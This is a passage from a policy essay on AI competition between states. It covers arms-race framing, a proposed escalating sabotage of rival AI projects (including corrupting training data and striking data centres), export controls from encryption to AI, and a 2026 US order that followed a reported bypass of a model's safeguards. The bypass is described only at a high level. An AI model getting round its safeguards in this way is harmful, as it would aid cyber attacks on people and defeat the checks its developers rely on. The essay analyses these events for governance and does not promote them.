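By this definition, most competition in AI is not an arms race. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), as summarised by Kempkey and colleagues, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon that rivals can count, that military spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending in real arms races, and that the relationship between rivals looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars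 tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

It is also unclear whether both sides are racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States has been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its controls on advanced chip sales to China.

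The case for calling AI competition an arms race begins with what Americans say they are doing. In 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), or AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the president has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies also say they fear falling behind. OpenAI told the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

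According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, investment in AI training doubled every year for nearly a decade. But much of this investment is commercial, and American companies would still compete with one another if China stopped competing. Military spending fits the definition of an arms race better. Kempkey and colleagues report that after drones proved decisive in Ukraine, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous weapons and defences against them, though they add that much of this investment may have had little to do with any particular demonstration.

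"Arms race" fairly describes the competition between Russia and Ukraine in AI-guided drones, where each side adapts its weapons to the other's within months. "Technology race" is more accurate for American and Chinese frontier models, though even that term overstates how much is known about China's aims.

How people describe AI competition can affect what states do. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep describing AI development as a race. In the worked example, a state would switch from restraint to arming if its estimate of the probability that its rival was arming rose from 30 to 40 per cent. Public declarations of a race could easily raise its estimate by that much.

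### Race talk as an argument against regulation

The idea of a race is also used in domestic politics to argue that a country must give up safety rules to win, an argument Abiri (2025) calls "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. At a summit in Paris that year, Vice President Vance said excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and accused authoritarian governments of using stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces.

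A rule binds only the companies that have to obey it, so a safer developer may fall behind a dangerous rival that ignores similar rules. Abiri replies that this argument depends on three doubtful assumptions.

- *A lead gained by removing rules would last.* In fact, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months.
- *Rules slow innovation a great deal.* Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty.
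- *Extra speed improves security by more than weaker oversight harms it.* Abiri thinks the reverse is true, because oversight keeps dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and hostile states.

The reply about short leads can also support the case against regulation, because a country only a few months ahead could lose its lead if a rule delays its companies by that long. Much of the research on whether rules help innovation also concerns environmental law and may not apply to AI. Abiri's point about security is stronger because it does not depend on rules placing no burden on companies. The effect of rules also depends on which ones are adopted. Z.ai's two-week safety delay, for example, did not stop GLM-5.3 from leading the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October.

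Companies that want less regulation have an interest in describing AI development as a race. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies with earlier industries that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. This is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it does not show that the claims are false.

More generally, talk of a race tends to overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, but it left out the case in which neither did.

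### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain an AI arms race without relying on trust. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

1. *Premise.* A state that built and controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals.
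2. *Premise.* A state that built it in a hurry could lose control of it, which would endanger every country.
3. *Conclusion from 1 and 2.* Rivals have strong reasons to stop such a project before it succeeds.
4. *Premise.* Rivals can find out about the project in time.
5. *Premise.* Rivals can disable it, and its owner cannot protect it well enough.
6. *Conclusion from 3, 4 and 5.* A state that understands this will expect sabotage and will not make a bid for dominance.

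The proposal describes sabotage that escalates in steps. Spies first read the developer's messages. Hackers or bribed employees may then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The next steps are open cyber attacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The proposal assumes that the milder steps will usually be enough. Building data centres underground would be only a limited defence, because it would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, raise costs to hundreds of billions of dollars and not stop sabotage by disloyal employees.

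Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists but has to be maintained. They argue that governments should make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, put data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that rivals do not attack a facility that only serves consumers. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether its owner was keeping to agreed limits, though they describe this idea as speculative.

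The analogy with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must decide when the rival's research has become intolerable. Sabotage also rewards acting early, unlike the submarine missiles that Jervis thought stabilising. As with nuclear weapons, though, a state that loses a data centre to sabotage can still retaliate against its attacker's.

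Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects outsiders to have trouble measuring a rival's progress towards AGI. Satellite images can reveal a large computing cluster but not what it is training. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise even for people with access to the model, and that better methods may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A spy inside the company might know more, but would still have to persuade a government to attack based on a forecast.

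Even a government with good information needs a red line, a stated limit that triggers a response if crossed. AI improves in many small steps, so there is no obvious place to draw one. Mueller points out that a precise red line makes a threat more believable but encourages the rival to go right up to it. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

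The proposal relies on deterrence, which requires each side to know that the other is ready to sabotage its AI projects, but covert sabotage works best if the victim blames a software fault. A developer that thinks its training run failed by accident will try again. If it suspects sabotage but cannot identify the culprit, it may retaliate against the wrong state.

Open attacks are easier to attribute and more likely to escalate. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, so a government that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage might do the same. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI sector in return may not deter an attack. As Mueller and two colleagues observe, a state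 losing the race might gladly accept equal damage, much as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. Preparing the lower rungs of the escalation ladder also means breaking into the rival's data centres in advance, which Buchanan thought states would mistake for an imminent attack.

James Fearon, another contributor to the same collection, disputes the premise about dominance. Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or stop every missile, because the rival could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems, and nobody could test the attack realistically beforehand. A state that fell behind in AI could therefore still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to risk a war over a data centre. This argument does not address the worry about losing control. It also reassures only governments that believe it, and Mueller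 stresses that leaders act on what they expect of the technology.

The proposal is much more convincing as a warning that an open bid for dominance would provoke sabotage than as a stable system. Mueller also suggests that China may not want to stop American research at all, because it could let American companies go first and copy the results. That strategy would fit the short lag between closed and open-weight models better than sabotage would.

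### How a race could make war more likely

Rendall and colleagues describe three ways, besides sabotage, that competition over AI could lead to war. First, a race would push armed forces to automate faster, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even let machines make launch decisions, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. Second, nobody can count AI the way they count aircraft, so two states might both expect to win a war. For example, one might not know that the other had already compromised its networks. Third, a state that expected to fall far behind might attack while it still could. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

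They are unsure how much these routes matter. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make an attack to prevent it less likely. AGI might also reduce the risk of war by helping states monitor agreements and avoid misjudging each other. Overall, they say, the effect of AGI on international relations is very hard to predict. They are more confident about another danger of a race, that developers in a hurry would spend less effort on keeping control of their systems.

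Experts also disagree about whether faster AI progress is safer. In a collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so quick and open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the danger, because competitors already cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a state that thinks it is in a race has good reasons to keep secrets.

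### Smaller wars as testing grounds

Most of this work concerns a direct clash between the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether other wars, including civil wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state, could also make a great-power war more likely. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

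These wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. Ukraine's Avengers system searches drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, while Russia's Lancet drones carry commercial Nvidia computing modules that help them recognise a target near the end of their flight. A network of states shares the lessons. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russia has used Iranian designs in Ukraine, and Iran has applied the lessons to weapons it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

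Skills spread as well as weapons, which bears on Kissinger and colleagues' premise 3, that AI spreads easily. Soldiers and other fighters learn in war how to evade jamming and fit new tools into existing tactics, and a model file doesn't contain all of this knowledge. Criminals may learn these skills too. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and Ukraine has investigated reports that cartel members joined its foreign legion for drone training. However, the attacks had increased before those reports, and only human skill, not AI, has spread this way so far.

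Kempkey and colleagues think it almost certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and likely that they will intensify arms racing. They call the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Arms races do not reliably cause wars, though they are more dangerous between established rivals such as the United States and China. The risk also depends on whether the new weapons favour attack.

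Smaller wars can also draw in great powers on opposite sides. None of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues argue that leaders repeatedly managed dangerous situations because they had hours to decide and established ways of talking to each other. They say AI could weaken both safeguards by speeding up combat and spreading convincing fakes.

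An example with invented numbers shows why this could matter. Suppose there are 50 proxy wars, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a crisis between great powers, and leaders defuse 99 per cent of such crises. The chance that at least one leads to a great-power war is about 5 per cent. If leaders defused only 95 per cent, it would be about 22 per cent. Leaders could therefore have a long record of success even if a small decline in crisis management would greatly increase the danger. They could also have such a record if the danger had always been low, and the Cold War record alone cannot settle which is true.

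The study's probability words refer to the direction of a change, not its size, so "likely" means that a risk will probably rise, perhaps by very little. Kempkey and colleagues base their terms on a scale used by British intelligence, on which "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 75 per cent, but they also use "somewhat likely", which is not on that scale. They did not estimate the risk of great-power war itself, and all their forecasts assume that smaller states and armed groups will obtain sufficiently capable AI.

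## Export controls on software, from encryption to AI models

Governments can also keep a technology from a rival by forbidding their own companies to supply it, which is less drastic than sabotage. In a law-journal article on AI, Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Legislators designed them mainly for goods that have to be shipped. Premise 3 of Kissinger and colleagues' argument, that governments cannot concentrate control over AI, depends partly on whether export controls can also govern code that anyone can copy.

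### Lists, licences, letters and deemed exports

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its control list describes restricted items by properties that an official can measure, such as how accurately a machine tool cuts. A model has no obvious such property, so when the Biden administration created a category for model weights in January 2025, it set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations used in training. But a fixed threshold covers less as training methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach a given ability, a model equal to one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and fall outside the category.

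A company usually needs a licence to export a listed item, and its application names the item, the buyer and the intended use. If the item is a machine, officials can later visit the buyer's factory to check that it is still there. A licence for a file gives much less assurance, because the buyer can keep the original to show inspectors and send a copy to anyone.

BIS can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Being able to act quickly is useful for software, which can be sent around the world within hours. However, a letter works only if US law can reach the company and the company still controls the code.

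A *deemed export* can happen without anything crossing a border. If an Indian engineer without permanent residence reads controlled chip designs in a Californian office, the law treats this as an export to India. This rule suits information better than the other export rules do, since people carry knowledge in their heads. But it depends on the company knowing who is looking. An employer can check the nationality of a few hundred engineers when it hires them, but a chatbot developer may have hundreds of millions of users and know little more about each than an email address.

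### Encryption as a munition

The United States has tried before to stop widely useful code from spreading abroad. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want its targets to have encryption it could not break.

The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s, the US government readily approved exports of software with 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the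 export version in eight days with about 120 workstations.

Regulators also had to separate code from speech. In 1994 the State Department allowed Phil Karn, an engineer, to export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had source code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. Phil Zimmermann had written PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and federal prosecutors investigated him for three years after it spread abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version by scanning its code from printed books, which Americans could legally export.

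President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. His order stated that the government was controlling encryption software because of what it could do, not because of any information it conveyed. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The next year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Also in 1999, a federal appeals court held in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that source code was protected speech. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but by then the government was relaxing the controls. From January 2000, companies could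 sell consumer products with keys of any length to most of the world after a technical review, and anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government.

The controls delayed strong encryption. For most of a decade, ordinary software sold abroad had weak keys, and the NSA may well have considered that a success. The controls also left a lasting flaw. In 2015, researchers found that an attacker could still trick modern browsers and many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

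The closest parallel between encryption and AI is the availability of foreign products. A control on one country's companies loses most of its effect once customers can get something as good elsewhere. The parallel is weaker for frontier models. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook, but nobody can write a frontier model that way, and printing the weights of Kimi K3 would take close to a billion pages. The free-speech argument is also harder to make for weights, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody can read weights. Finally, relaxing the encryption rules made users safer because strong encryption mostly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that writes exploits could endanger people who never use it.

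### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A later attempt at export control targeted harmful code. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on common control lists and write them into their own laws. The United States and Russia are members, but China is not. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software" to its lists, after reports that European firms such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

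The drafters tried to spare researchers by listing the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software and the technology for developing such software, but not the software itself. They still defined intrusion software very broadly, as software that gets past a computer's protections and either extracts data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. Almost any exploit does the latter. A researcher in Berlin who told an American software maker how to exploit a flaw in its product might therefore be exporting controlled technology, even though the maker needed that explanation to repair the flaw.

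BIS proposed American rules in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, partly because its own engineers in different countries discuss flaws with one another. Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan, where researchers reveal flaws to manufacturers for prize money, because it could not be sure of complying. The United States withdrew its proposal and reopened negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and narrowed the control on software to tools that command intrusion software. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

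The episode shows how hard it is to write a technical definition that covers attack tools but not defensive work. The members solved part of the problem by considering why people were exchanging the information. AI developers face the same difficulty when deciding which requests for help with vulnerabilities to refuse. The correction was slow, and a similar delay could leave controls on AI out of date, since open-weight models have been matching the cyber skills of closed ones within four to seven months.

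Despite the problems with Wassenaar, controls on harmful software can still be useful. In 2016 Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence. It could do this because the firm was in Italy, sold a finished product and knew its customers. In these respects, a company that runs a frontier model on its own servers is more like Hacking Team than like a researcher reporting a bug.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

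In June 2026 the US government used export controls against such a company for the first time. Its approach at the start of the month had been gentler. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, federal agencies would use a new clearinghouse to examine certain frontier models up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that developers could choose whether to take part and that the White House said it was not introducing mandatory licensing.

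Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about it.

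At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, with immediate effect, to have a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

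The Commerce Department removed the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The department had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the risk that an approved user would pass the technology on, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

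OpenAI, a competitor, also came under pressure. On 26 June, after a request from the administration, it released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). No published order required this.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail badly enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". By Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

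Anthropic disputed how serious the fault was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the release without finding a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model impossible to trick, so the government's standard would stop almost every new release.

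Anthropic then gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. It reported on 30 June that models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 had identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to show that a flaw could be exploited. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

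If that is right, attackers could still do everything the report had shown Fable 5 could do. On the day of the order they could have used GPT-5.5, or Kimi K2.7, which Washington had no power to withdraw. The comparison comes from the company with most to gain from it, but the government has published nothing that contradicts it. The end of the dispute also suggests that the fault was narrow, since the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

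The government's best argument is that on 12 June nobody knew whether a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards would lead to a larger one. Fable 5 had been public for three days and had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a short pause to find out could have been reasonable. This argument does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was already limited to organisations Anthropic had checked. It also does not explain why the order distinguished users by nationality, since an American criminal could misuse a bypass as easily as a foreign one.

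Politics may also have played a part. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the decision "baffling" because the government was loosening controls on chip sales to China while cutting off allies who were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems.

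On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked whether the capability was unique to one model, whether the department had judged all models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been able to fix the fault first. The last question matters because Sacks and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the days before the order.

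Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since proposed a common way to score a bypass, based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would have let both sides debate the severity of the bypass rather than each other's motives.

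### Is an answer from a hosted model an export?

Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers. A user abroad typed a request and received text in reply, so it is unclear whether the company had exported anything that the law covers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might treat as the export:

| Possible export | How well it fits the regulations | Whom a control would affect |
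|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Well, because the file is the technology itself | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, since users never receive the file |
| Particular answers | Arguably, if an answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who receive such answers |
| Any use of the model | Poorly, because a user of an online service does not receive the underlying technology | Every foreign user |

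Lutnick's letter depended on the last of these, which has the weakest legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because neither necessarily reveals the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A foreign engineer who rents an American server to run a calculation receives the result but not the server's design, and someone who asks Fable 5 a question is in much the same position.

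Congress seems to have read the law in a similar way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the law already covered such use, although legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt.

The government's best reply is that access to Fable 5 may eventually transfer some of its technology through distillation, if a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software, which companies distribute as object code, the version a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The possibility of extraction alone therefore does not seem to be enough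 to make access a deemed export.

The comparison is imperfect, because distillation is more than a possibility. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. But distillation takes many thousands of answers, so while this argument could justify controls on bulk use by foreign AI developers, it does little to justify cutting off a Canadian programmer who asks a few dozen questions a day.

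The government could argue that a model's instructions for building a controlled cyber weapon are themselves controlled technology. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the text. Lutnick's letter did not make this argument. It named the two models rather than a kind of answer, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries.

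No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no existing control category covered cloud-hosted models. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government therefore never had to defend its reading of "release", and it could send another such letter. A company given a ninety-minute deadline will probably comply before it challenges the letter.

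The rules have since moved further from controlling models. The Biden-era category for model weights, 4E091, applied only to closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that had created the category. On 19 November 2026 it formally removed the category in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and noted that the earlier rule had never been enforced. The new rule restricts how Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. It does this by continuing to control the delivery of chips, without declaring remote use an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to such companies.

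### Published weights and the remaining chokepoints

The June order showed that a government can withdraw a hosted frontier model worldwide in an evening. That counts against premise 3, at least for closed models from companies within the government's reach. Nobody could do the same to a model whose weights are public.

American export law mostly does not restrict open-weight models, because the regulations do not cover published information and software. The 2025 rule likewise excluded these models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for leaving most open AI development outside the controls. It is hard to see what controlling them would have achieved. A ban on publishing would bind American developers, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from China. After publication, the developer no longer decides who has the file, so a licence requirement at that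 point would be pointless.

According to a Just Security article on open models, export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access without addressing domestic misuse. The controls might also push users towards foreign models without such checks.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still act at certain chokepoints. One is before a model is published, although only Beijing can require the developer of a Chinese model to wait. Another is the supply of chips.

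Hosting companies are another chokepoint. Most people who run a large open-weight model rent the machines, and the host can check customers' identities, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, even though it did not develop the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) therefore argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to prevent misuse. However, a determined attacker can rent from a careless host in another country, buy a few second-hand servers or use a smaller model.

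Some American politicians would go further and keep Chinese models off American hosts. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports a proposal to make companies liable for hosting them, and Bessent has described sanctions as "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. A hosting ban might reduce American firms' dependence on Chinese developers, but it would do little to prevent cyber attacks, because attackers could run the same weights elsewhere.

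### Vetted access as an alternative

A developer that keeps its weights private can also limit access to users it has vetted, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, and it initially limited the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The partial release of Mythos 5 on 26 June combined this method with export control, since the government approved the list of users.

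Vetting is better targeted than an export licence, which separates foreigners from Americans. A developer can ask whether an applicant runs a power company's security team, wherever that company is. It can also monitor approved users and withdraw one user's access without cutting off the others. In June, by contrast, defenders in countries such as Japan and Germany lost access to Mythos 5 because of a fault in a different product.

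The method becomes less secure as the list grows. Suppose that one approved organisation in 1,000 has an employee who would misuse the model or let someone else in. The chance that there is at least one such employee is about 18 per cent with 200 organisations and nearly 100 per cent with 10,000. But a list of 200 leaves out most hospitals and water companies, and nearly all the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Monitoring can reduce the damage from approving the wrong organisation, but it requires customers to let the developer see how they use the model.

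It also gives private companies a great deal of power. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that they become gatekeepers for a strategically important technology, though their commercial interests may differ from the public's. Government approval of the list does not remove this concern if officials can reward friendly firms and punish others. The Stimson Center fears that governments could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to protect people.

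Legislators could specify in law who decides, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has neither a standard process for assessing such risks nor proportionate remedies when it finds one. Two of the House members who questioned Lutnick have since backed rival bills. Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) explain in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that Ted Lieu's bill would let the homeland security secretary slow or halt frontier models, while Jay Obernolte's would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. Either would be better than a secret letter if it required evidence and allowed a quick appeal. Neither would help against a model that is already public, so limiting a capability to vetted users can protect people only until an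 open-weight model has the same capability.

### The dispute over cryptography research

Export controls and vetting both restrict who can use a model, but a dispute in December 2026 was over whether researchers should stop seeking certain knowledge. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

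Anthropic and OpenAI had both found weaknesses in cryptography in use today. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed such discoveries, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The two statements may be consistent, because a flaw that few people know how to use can be serious without being urgent for the public.

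The companies replied on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they did not affect the new *post-quantum* standards, which rely on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies would move their own systems to these standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned. They announced no pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods.

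Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. The paper described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication warned designers without exposing anyone. The December findings are different because they concern cryptography that already protects the internet. Keeping the method secret also harms defenders less than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because the remedy is to move to the new standards however the attack works.

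None of this is a reason to stop the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, objected to slowing it in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She favours careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Two companies made theirs separately, within months, which supports her argument. A pause would bind only those that agreed to it, while a foreign laboratory or intelligence service could keep looking and tell nobody.

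The NSA has some reason for caution. A spy could steal a new finding or a careless employee could leak it, and replacing cryptography across banks, hospitals and government departments takes years. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages could also use the finding to read them later, even after the sender has changed systems. A small team with tight security would reduce these risks. But the request came just as governments were urging everyone to move to new standards that cryptographers have studied for far less time than the old ones. If those standards also contain a weakness, finding it before the move would be much less disruptive than finding it after.

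The agency has little legal power to insist. The export regulations exempt published information and most basic research, and the encryption cases of the 1990s made judges wary of letting the government license what scientists write. The NSA faced a similar problem when academic cryptography began to grow in the 1970s. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials agreed on a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send the NSA their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice.

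## Chips, verification and agreements between states

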